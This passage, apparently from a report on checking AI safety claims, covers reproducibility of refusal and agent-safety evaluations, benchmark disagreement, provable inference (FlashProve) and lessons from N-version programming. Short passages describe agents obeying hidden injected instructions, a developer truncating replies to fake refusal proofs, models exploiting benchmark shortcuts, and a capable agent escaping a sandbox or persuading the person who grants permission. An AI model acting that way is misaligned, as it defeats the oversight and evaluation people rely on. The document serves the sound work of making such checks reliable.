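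Even a strict grading rule leaves evaluators with choices, such as how to count unusable responses. In another part of the audit, 41 of the 1,200 responses from DeepSeek's model were unusable because of problems such as cut-off replies and failed requests. Barrios and Barrios counted these as wrong, which gave the model an accuracy of 79.2%. Excluding them would have raised it to about 82%.

### Changes to a hosted model

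A checker who copies the wording, the software and the grader may still be testing a different model. Some providers swap the weights without notice, and sometimes the company running the model doesn't know that anything has changed. In a September 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic described three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse on and off for several weeks. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to that model. Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

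An outsider who tested Sonnet 4 that August would have measured an unintended mixture. The outsider could not have repeated the measurement in October, and Anthropic could not have confirmed it by testing the model as designed. With open weights, a checker can avoid this problem by recording the exact version of the file. For a hosted model, the best available substitute is to record the date and time of every request, and to send the same small set of requests at the start and end of the run to see whether the answers have shifted.

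### When the same model and the same request give different answers

Hosted models give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that tells the software to take the most probable token every time. People often assume this setting switches off a model's randomness. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why the answers still vary in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

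The disagreement starts with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Many models run in a number format called bf16, which keeps between two and three significant digits, and each token requires an enormous number of additions.

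A graphics chip splits a long sum into pieces, works on them in parallel and combines the results. The split depends on the chip and on the kernel, the low-level program that does the calculation. Two kinds of chip can therefore get slightly different totals from the same weights and text.

The result also depends on how much work arrives at once. A server groups requests from many users into a batch because this is much more efficient, and many kernels split their sums differently for large and small batches. If the server ran the same batch again, it would get exactly the same numbers. But users can't control who else is sending requests, so their results vary with how busy the server is.

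Rounding differences usually don't change which token is chosen, because the most probable token is far more likely than the others. Occasionally two tokens are almost tied, and the rounding decides between them. The model then continues from different text, and the two replies can become very different.

Horace He and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 of the 1,000 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the kernels so that each sum followed the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26. The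 open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since added modes that keep the order of sums fixed in this way.

These modes don't guarantee the same numbers on different chips. Barrios and Barrios found this when they moved part of their work from one graphics chip to another. They had expected at least 95% of the models' scores to agree within 0.05, on a scale where zero separates "safe" from "unsafe". Only 37% to 41% did, and the largest difference was 0.375. Yet the model produced the same label in 128 of the 130 cases they ran on both chips. When they repeated the full test on the second chip, the overall measure of how well the models ranked scenes changed by no more than 0.001.

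That reproduction fails if checkers require identical scores but succeeds if they only compare conclusions, so the parties have to agree beforehand on how closely results must match. The 2 labels in 130 that changed also matter more for some claims than others. They hardly affect a refusal rate, but one changed answer refutes a claim that a model never gives out a certain piece of information.

Deterministic software is very useful for catching invented or miscounted results, because a checker can require an exact match. It can also make a test less informative by hiding how much a model's answers vary. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time under normal settings, a deterministic run may record a refusal every time and miss the 40% of cases in which users would get an answer. A developer could publish one deterministic run for others to reproduce and a set of ordinary, randomised runs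 to estimate the refusal rate.

### Tests that share a name for what they measure

People also compare results from different tests, and expect a model that does well on one agent safety benchmark to do well on others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks. One measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, two measure whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and the fourth measures whether they break rules to meet a target.

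The four rankings agreed about as much as random orderings would (Kendall's *W* = 0.10, *p* = 0.94). *W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on the first and last benchmarks but the safest on one of the two tests of hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often, but every attack in that test succeeded against it.

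This is weaker evidence of chaos than it looks. The benchmarks cover different risks, and a model that refuses to help with fraud need not also ignore instructions planted in an email. Some of the rankings also contain little information. On one benchmark, ten of the twelve models scored zero. On the harmful-task benchmark, which used 50 tasks per model, the 95% interval was 1% to 13% for a score of 4% and 6% to 24% for a score of 12%, so much of the order in the middle could be luck.

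The disagreement between the two tests of hidden instructions is harder to explain away. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 0% on InjecAgent and 100% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to capable models following every instruction, and note that AgentDojo ranked models similarly across its simulated workplaces. But a scoring mistake could produce the same consistency. They calculated attack success as one minus the benchmark's "security" score, which is correct only if a higher security score means fewer successful attacks. If it means more, the strongest correlation in their data, between AgentDojo and the rule-breaking test, would change from −0.53 to +0.53, and the two tests would tend to agree. An outsider could easily afford to check this by reading a few dozen transcripts.

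"Attack success rate" means different things in different studies. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of attacks on agents and looked closely at 22 that released code, data or other materials, along with 11 benchmarks. A success could mean that the model wrote forbidden text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information, finished a harmful task, manipulated another agent or changed something in an outside system. The paper suggests reporting separately whether an attack changed the model's reply, the agent's plan or action, or the state of the world. If an attack gets an agent to agree to delete a file but the agent can't find it, the attack would count under the first two but not the third.

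Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike quantities or rest on measurements too poor to support them. A common problem is that studies allow different numbers of attempts. If an attack has a 5% chance of working each time, a study that tries it once per request will report about 5%. A study that tries it 50 times and counts any success will report about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but someone comparing them could conclude that the second study tested a far less safe model, when both tested the same one. A difference in rates may also come from using harmful requests that aren't comparable or graders that make different kinds of mistakes.

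### A headline figure that rests on few tasks

METR, the group behind RE-Bench, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI models called the "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. To estimate it, METR runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve in which the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

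The method, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), originally used 170 tasks, only 14 of which took a person eight hours or more. Even hundreds of successes on ten-minute tasks give almost no information about where a strong model starts to fail. In late 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

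METR then enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of them in that longest group. Its February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was still uncertain, at about 14.5 hours with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that the measurement was extremely noisy because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. If a model passes about half of 31 tasks, the 95% margin on its pass rate is ±18 percentage points, and different results on a few tasks can shift the task length at which the curve crosses 50% by many hours.

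METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, groups of related tasks and individual attempts, which accounts for the clustering described above. An outsider who reran the same tasks with the same agent would probably get a result much closer to 14.5 hours than either end of the interval is, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to have. An outsider who built a new set of long tasks might get 7 hours or 40 without contradicting METR. Outsiders can therefore easily reproduce a finding that a model's horizon is below some danger threshold by rerunning the original tasks, but would find it difficult to confirm with new ones.

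### Governments run the same tests

Government institutes that cooperate and have technical staff should be best placed to run the same evaluation identically in several places. An international network of them tried this in its first joint exercise, led by the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore in November 2024. The participants tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had to use. They reported that small differences in method, and in how each had optimised the model to run, could affect the results.

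A second exercise, in 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages. People and an AI judge both graded the replies. They did not always agree, and the institutes recommended keeping people involved. A third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents and covered leaked information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes ran it to improve the tests and did not present the results as a verdict on the models.

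The teams in these exercises shared test materials, agreed on instructions and had colleagues to ask when something looked wrong. They still had trouble lining up their results, which suggests that an outsider without these advantages, working from a published report, will often fail to match it for innocent reasons. This is also a reason to do such comparisons before a dispute arises. Two teams that already know how much their set-ups make their results differ can tell a real discrepancy from the usual one.

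### What a rerun needs on record

Much of this trouble goes away if the first team writes down what it did. The table lists what a checker needs for a refusal test or an agent test.

| Record | What a checker can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, and date and time of each request | Whether the model has changed |
| Complete prompts, including hidden instructions and formatting examples | Whether wording explains the difference |
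| Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and attempts per item | Whether both runs gave the model the same chances |
| Agent software and its version, tools, time limits and retries | Whether the model or the program around it failed |
| Grading rule, judge model and its prompt, human agreement, treatment of unusable replies | Whether the replies differ or only the grades |
| Chip, serving software and number format, where known | Whether an exact match is a reasonable thing to expect |
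| Result for every item, and how the team chose the items | How large the error is and which items cause the disagreement |

The last row is the most useful for the effort it takes. With results for every item, a checker can compare the two runs request by request and see where they differ, which is far more sensitive than comparing two percentages. If a developer has good reason to withhold the requests, a checker can still do some of this comparison with numbered results.

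Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard for agent benchmarks with eight items, including variation between runs with 95% intervals, a check on any AI judge, the severity of harms and how often the agent refuses harmless tasks. The items all help a reader interpret a score, but they don't include the model version, the prompt or the version of the agent software, so a report could meet the standard in full and still leave a checker unable to rerun the test. Releasing files doesn't guarantee that a checker can rerun it either. Baek and colleagues selected their 22 studies because each had made something public, but they caution that this does not show that the materials are complete or that they run.

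Barrios and Barrios come closer to providing what a rerun needs. They list the exact version of each open model, print the whole prompt and name the chips. They also disclose that they had to test two Claude models through a subscription. Usage limits interrupted those runs, and about 70% of the cases were scored with a more stripped-down set-up than the rest. Without this disclosure, anyone who reran the test with one set-up throughout might have wasted days looking for the cause of a small difference.

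A perfect record of an evaluation only ensures that a second team can get the same number. Yu and colleagues point out that benchmarks routinely treat a refusal rate as if it measured harm. They suggest at least multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. A model in their example refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. The rates look similar, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common, so the model would answer about six times as many of them. Readers can find an error in the published table by checking the arithmetic. For violent content, the result is larger than the share of requests the model did not refuse, which is impossible when the multiplier is below one.

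The audit by Barrios and Barrios also contains the clearest case of a repeatable score that measures the wrong thing. In one part of a benchmark called MSSBench, they correctly labelled 82.3% of the cases without looking at the pictures, by calling an image unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels. This rule matched or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which did clearly better at 88.4%. The safe photographs came from a standard collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where images tend to be larger.

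Anyone who reran that benchmark would have got the same scores. The models did not appear to be using the shortcut, since the two best open models ranked the scenes almost as well after Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same size. But the score alone could not have shown this, and a developer could have trained a model to exploit image size without anyone noticing. Finding the flaw required only the image files and their labels, not access to any model. On the corrected version they released, the size rule does no better than chance. That version has just 88 pairs of images, so it can't separate commercial models whose scores differ by less than about 4.5 points.

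## Mechanisms that are costly to build and quick to check

Sometimes a checker can confirm an answer without repeating the work that produced it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check the answer. The checker doesn't need to know how someone found the factors or whether that person is honest.

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small because people had to inspect them line by line. If a short check can cover a complicated mechanism, only the check has to be small, and the developer may not need to weaken the mechanism to make it checkable. The developer may have to do a great deal of extra computing instead. So far, only some kinds of claim allow such a check.

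### Counting ballots instead of inspecting software

Vote-counting machines run software that voters can't inspect, and a bug or an attacker could change a result. A risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, checks the result against the paper ballots without relying on the software. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

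Suppose the machines report 55% for one candidate and 45% for the other. In BRAVO, a 2012 method by Mark Lindeman, Stark and Vincent Yates, the auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) for every sampled ballot that favours the reported winner and by 0.9 (0.45/0.5) for every ballot that favours the loser, and they stop when it reaches 20. If the election was a tie, the two multipliers average 1, and the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the reported winner lost, the chance is smaller. If the reported percentages are right, the auditors need about 608 ballots on average.

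That figure is the same whether 100,000 people voted or ten million. It depends on the margin and is roughly 2 ln(1/*α*)/*m*², where *α* is the accepted risk of confirming a wrong winner and *m* is the margin as a fraction. A one-point margin would take about 60,000 ballots.

Auditors can check fewer ballots if the machines keep a record of how they read each one, because individual ballots can then be compared with their records. Each misreading shifts the margin by at most two votes, so to produce a false ten-point win, the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance of drawing 59 ballots and finding no error would then be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 matching ballots give the same assurance as about 600 without the records. Similarly, results for every item make it easier to compare two runs of an AI evaluation.

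The audit works only if voters had a chance to check the paper and officials kept it safe. AI evaluations usually have no equivalent of the paper, because the replies and logs sit on the developer's own machines. A developer can partly make up for this by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to the exact contents of a file without revealing them. If the developer publishes the fingerprint of 500 replies before anyone grades them, it can't replace the embarrassing ones afterwards without being detected. But it could have replaced them before publishing, and the fingerprint doesn't show where the replies came from.

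### Short checks of very long proofs

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker, such as the core of Lean, a language for writing mathematics and proofs about software, rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a mathematician, a search program or an untrustworthy AI could have written it. A bug in the checker could let a false proof through, but the core is small enough for people to study, and others have written their own checkers to run on the same proofs.

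Programmers can use such proofs to show that a program has a property on every input. Testing covers one input at a time, and there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs of 1,000 bytes. Until recently, the proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, a well-known success, took 20 person-years.

AI has drastically reduced the work of formally verifying software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software large numbers of random inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases had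 to patch them before it could complete the proof.

A typical proof shows that a test program built from one of the libraries cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers commonly take over machines by exploiting memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. The proof doesn't show that the library computes the right answer, and it doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or parts of the library that the test program never uses.

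The proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple chip design, while most PCs and servers use x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers the behaviour of an entire x86 program running under Linux, including the standard library built into the program. Both projects' proofs are about the finished machine code, so a user doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

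A proof can be vastly longer than what it proves. Smith counts 180 million lines of proofs for the 123 libraries, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project at a billion lines. Nobody will, or needs to, read that many lines. *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a smaller example, in which AI agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code for a children's counting game, tuned to run faster than any program a person had written for it. Few people could follow the code, but a single Lean theorem covers every byte it prints on up to 64 threads.

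People still have to read the theorem, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes what the theorem states. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, since an empty list is never out of order. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

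In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had a model describe some of the company's software in Lean. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the software is correct, because a proof about a description of the code doesn't cover the places where the two differ. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under what assumptions.

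How much people still have to read depends on the subject. The cryptography company Succinct had Claude turn the arguments in a cryptography paper into Lean proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people may have to check a thousand lines of theorem statements and definitions for a full protocol. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. A specialist could do it in days, so the check is open to far more people than an audit of the proofs themselves, though not to amateurs.

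### Proving which model wrote a reply

A provider can prove that particular weights produced a particular reply to a prompt, because that is a precise statement about arithmetic, whereas nobody can write down in Lean what makes a reply harmless. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces such proofs, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users otherwise can't tell whether a reply came from the model the developer named or from a cheaper one substituted by a routing service or an attacker.

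The provider first commits to the weights. It encodes them, divides the result into pieces, and computes a hash of each piece, a short string that changes unpredictably if anything in the piece changes. It then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the provider reveal any piece later and show that it belonged to the original. The provider can't alter any weight without changing the final hash. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this step takes about 39 minutes per model and covers about 16 million requests. A client downloads 6.5 MB once.

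The provider then has to show that it did the arithmetic correctly, without making the client repeat it. A trick that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows why this is possible. A language model's computation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. Multiplying *A* and *B* by the usual method takes 125 billion multiplications. The checker can pick a random column of numbers *r*, compute *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and see whether they match, which takes 75 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p* and each entry of *r* is drawn at random from the *p* possible values, the chance that a wrong *C* passes this check is at most 1/*p*. FlashProve uses a prime of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

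Freivalds's check requires the client to see the matrices, which here include the secret weights. FlashProve avoids this by encoding the numbers so that the client needs to check only a few entries. In a Reed–Solomon code, a list of numbers defines a curve, and the encoded list gives the curve's height at more points than are needed to draw it. Two different curves of this kind can meet at only a limited number of points, so changing one number in the original list changes most of the encoded list. If the encoded list is twice as long as the original, checking one random entry has at least an even chance of catching a substitution, and checking 40 would miss it less than once in a trillion times. The real protocol is more complicated because a dishonest provider might submit a list that isn't a valid encoding.

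The provider derives the locations to check by hashing what it has already committed to, so the client doesn't need to be present to choose them. The provider also can't know them in advance and prepare only those places. To make the proof zero-knowledge, it mixes random numbers into the encoding so that the revealed pieces disclose nothing about the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the limit on one FlashProve commitment at 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 requests a batch, which agrees with the reported figure. After reaching this limit, the provider has to commit again.

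Finally, the client checks the proof, which takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, according to Pogorelec. An ordinary laptop should therefore be fast enough. The client needs no graphics chip and never sees the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. On a single H100 graphics chip, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, and the proof for each 1,024-token request is 18.8 MB. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, mentions just one previous system that had produced such proofs for Maverick. That system needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast.

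Proving still takes much more chip time than running the model normally. Constantin puts it at 70 to 95 times as much. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, takes a similar range of 71 to 93 from FlashProve's technical report. The figure depends on how busy the server used for comparison is. Pogorelec gives about 72 times on average against a standard server, and about 94 times when that server is busiest and therefore most efficient.

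### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

Most of the 110 tokens a second are tokens the model reads rather than generates. Solberg explains that under the default policy, a proof checks only one output token, the one the model rates most likely to follow the text in the window. Proving a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs. At the published speeds, that means 77 minutes on the H100, a 9.4 GB download for the client and 2.4 hours of checking. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but it doesn't require each token to be the model's first choice. This looser standard gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat.

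The window is also short, at 1,024 tokens. The earlier cost estimate for the refusal test was based on 300 tokens for each request and 1,000 for each reply, which together wouldn't fit. A long set of hidden instructions could fill the window on its own.

FlashProve does not check the random choice of tokens that commercial models normally use. It also accepts a truncated reply as complete. This matters especially for refusals, because if a model apologises and then gives the harmful information anyway, a developer could cut the reply after the apology and obtain a valid proof of what looks like a refusal.

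A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve proves a slightly different version of the model from the one providers usually serve. It replaces the usual rounded arithmetic with whole numbers, which give the same total when added in any order and so avoid the disagreements between chips described earlier. According to Solberg, the whole-number version's first-choice token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, which would be 34 to 47 positions in a 500-token text. Song argues that an honest provider running the normal version would sometimes be unable to produce a proof.

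Anthropic presented the work as "intermediate progress", and within weeks other researchers published systems with different compromises. Solberg's Sable proves a whole reply, including the random sampling and the decision to stop. For a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model, proving costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model. The proof is bigger (135 MiB), takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, and isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open models. Its whole-number model also matches the original less often, at 86.3% of positions, although it scores 81.8% on the MMLU knowledge test against the original's 83.2%.

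By contrast, Song leaves normal serving unchanged. The provider records what the model computed and later proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for ordinary rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computing behind every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and takes 6.6 times as much work to prove. Song's full tests so far have used much smaller models than Maverick.

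Checking is also quickest for smaller models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds. A small filter that screens requests might therefore be more practical to prove than the large model behind it. A claim about refusals may depend on both, and a proof that the committed model wrote a reply doesn't show that the filter ran.

An overhead of 70 to 95 times rules out proving everything a popular service does, but it is manageable for a test. Proving five hundred exchanges short enough for the window, with one proof each under the looser policy, would take the same 77 minutes and cost about $4, assuming the chip costs $3 an hour. A provider could also prove a random 1% of its normal traffic, chosen after it had signed the replies, for somewhat less than it costs to serve all of that traffic. If evaluators demanded proofs during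 a test and customers later received proofs against the same commitment, both groups would know they had used the same weights. That would settle one of the disputes described earlier, in which a provider changes a model without changing its name.

FlashProve also shows that the checker itself needs checking. Claude helped write it, and because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic had the main guarantees proved in Lean: an honest proof passes, a false one almost never does, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. Anthropic supplies two proof checkers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

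### Cheaper evidence about which model ran

A checker who has the weights can run the model again on a random sample of requests. If a provider has used a cheaper model for a share *f* of its replies, the chance that *n* random reruns include at least one of those replies is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 95%. Three hundred reruns use about as much computing as three or four FlashProve proofs of the same length.

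Because chips round numbers differently, a rerun may not match the original output word for word, even when the provider was honest. TOPLOC, a system that Solberg describes, has the provider save a compact record of the model's internal activity. The checker then reruns the model and tests whether the activity in the rerun is close enough to that record. If two parties rerun the model and get different results, a referee with little computing power can sometimes work out which is wrong.

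This method requires the model's weights. Song points out that customers of a closed model don't have them, and often lack the hidden instructions and the random seed as well. A government institute or an appointed auditor could keep a secure copy and do the reruns, but everyone else would have to trust its results. Even with open weights, a model the size of Maverick needs expensive hardware. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that most clients can't rerun a large model and full proofs are too expensive for providers. However, *AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview from FAR.AI, reports that work over the past two years has been closing the gap between full proofs and normal running speed, and could make real-time proofs for the most capable models plausible in the coming years.

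A secure chip can provide evidence using far fewer resources. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has vouched for. A client checks the signature almost instantly and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* explains that this shows where a computation happened, not that its result is mathematically correct. Companies already use this method. Google's Private AI Compute gives its servers credentials only after comparing their fingerprints with internal reference values. Outsiders who want to make the same comparison also need those values and a way to know what the approved software does.

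In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from secure chips with inexpensive equipment. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that looks genuine. This is a problem when the party being checked owns the chips and the building that houses them. Signed statements are still useful against an outside attacker or a careless supplier, who may never have physical access to the hardware, but they are weaker evidence when the provider is determined to cheat.

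| Method | Cost to the provider | What the checker needs | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve proof | 70 to 95 times normal running | An ordinary processor and about 20 seconds | The hash functions, the protocol and the checking program |
| Rerunning a sample | Little beyond keeping records | The weights, the full prompts and hardware to run the model | That the provider couldn't predict the sample |
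| Signed statement from a secure chip | Little | The manufacturer's public key and the fingerprint of approved software | The manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted the key |

Only the proof in the first row lets a stranger check a closed model without trusting an auditor or a chip maker. If the provider already publishes its weights, reruns are usually better value.

### Which model ran, and whether it is safe

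All these methods establish facts about a computation. If the committed model gives dangerous instructions, FlashProve can prove that it did, and the proof will be as valid as one for a refusal. Proving every reply behind the 94% claim would not make the requests any harder.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a much more ambitious case for proof in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that people cannot expect to outwit an AI far more capable than themselves, but that even such an AI cannot do what mathematics rules out. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people could let a powerful AI search for proofs and then check them without having to trust the AI. They proposed extracting what neural networks have learned into ordinary code that people can prove things about, and building hardware that would run code only if it came with a proof that it met a specification.

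The part of this plan that relied on AI to find the proofs looks much stronger than it did in 2023. The 123 libraries and Gopinathan's counting program are good evidence for it. The step from neural networks to provable code has much less support. The libraries were ordinary software to begin with, and FlashProve and Sable prove only what a network computed on one input, not how it would behave on others.

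The plan also needs safety specifications, which are hard to write. "The model never helps anyone build a weapon" would require a formal definition of help that covers every possible text and reader. The same chemistry explanation could be harmless to a student and give someone else the information they lacked to build a weapon. A narrow definition would miss some harmful help, and one broad enough to cover all of it would also forbid much ordinary teaching.

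Limits on what a system can physically or digitally do are much easier to specify. A developer might prove that the software confining an agent cannot open a network connection without a signed permission. If the proof covers the machine code that actually runs and the hardware works as assumed, the limit holds even when the agent is trying to escape. Outsiders can check the proof without learning anything about the model. But someone still has to decide when to sign the permission, and a capable agent may find it easier to persuade that person than to break the software.

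## What many independent checkers add

Few claims about AI safety come with a proof, so someone usually has to look for mistakes. The argument for making safety mechanisms easy to check assumes that more independent checkers will find more mistakes. How many more they find depends on whether any of them actually check and how similar they are to each other.

### Four kinds of independence

Checkers are financially independent if the party making the claim, such as a developer, neither pays them nor can punish them. They are independent in method if they test in different ways, for example if one tries to talk a model out of its refusals while others only count them. They are independent in data if they use different test items, and in tools if they use different software and different AI judges.

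Ten students who rerun a developer's refusal test with the same requests and the same AI judge are independent only financially. An exact rerun repeats any flaw in the requests, so all ten will miss it.

If each of ten checkers has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so together they find it 89% of the time. But suppose none of them can see half of all flaws, perhaps because they all test in English. They then find a flaw only 45% of the time, and no number of similar checkers could raise this above 50%. An eleventh checker like them would add about one percentage point. Someone who tested only in other languages, with a 20% chance of finding each of the hidden flaws, would add ten.

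### Programs that failed together

Engineers hoped N-version programming would produce very reliable software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the vote is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

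Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

Programs are statistically independent in their failures if learning that one has failed on an input does not change the chance that another has failed on it too. Keeping the programmers apart did not make their programs independent in this sense, because the programmers misunderstood the same things. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between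 them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that compilers and testing remove individual slips but leave common misunderstandings. They concluded that using several versions may improve reliability less than it would if the programs failed independently, though they did not conclude that several versions are useless.

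AI developers could easily make the same mistake by multiplying the miss rates of their layers of protection. If a filter and a monitor each miss one attack in 1,000, only one attack in a million gets past both if their failures are independent, but an attack in an unusual language might defeat both for the same reason. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Even confirming a joint miss rate of one in a million would take about three million attacks without a joint miss.

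*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-input trial, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if they had failed independently. These shared failures occurred across companies and programming languages. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller.

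Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing mistakes peculiar to one checker, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the checkers make.

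### When the checkers share a model

Outside checkers may well use an AI model to write test requests or grade replies. If they all use the same model, they in effect have a single grader, however many people are involved. Using different models helps less than one might expect.

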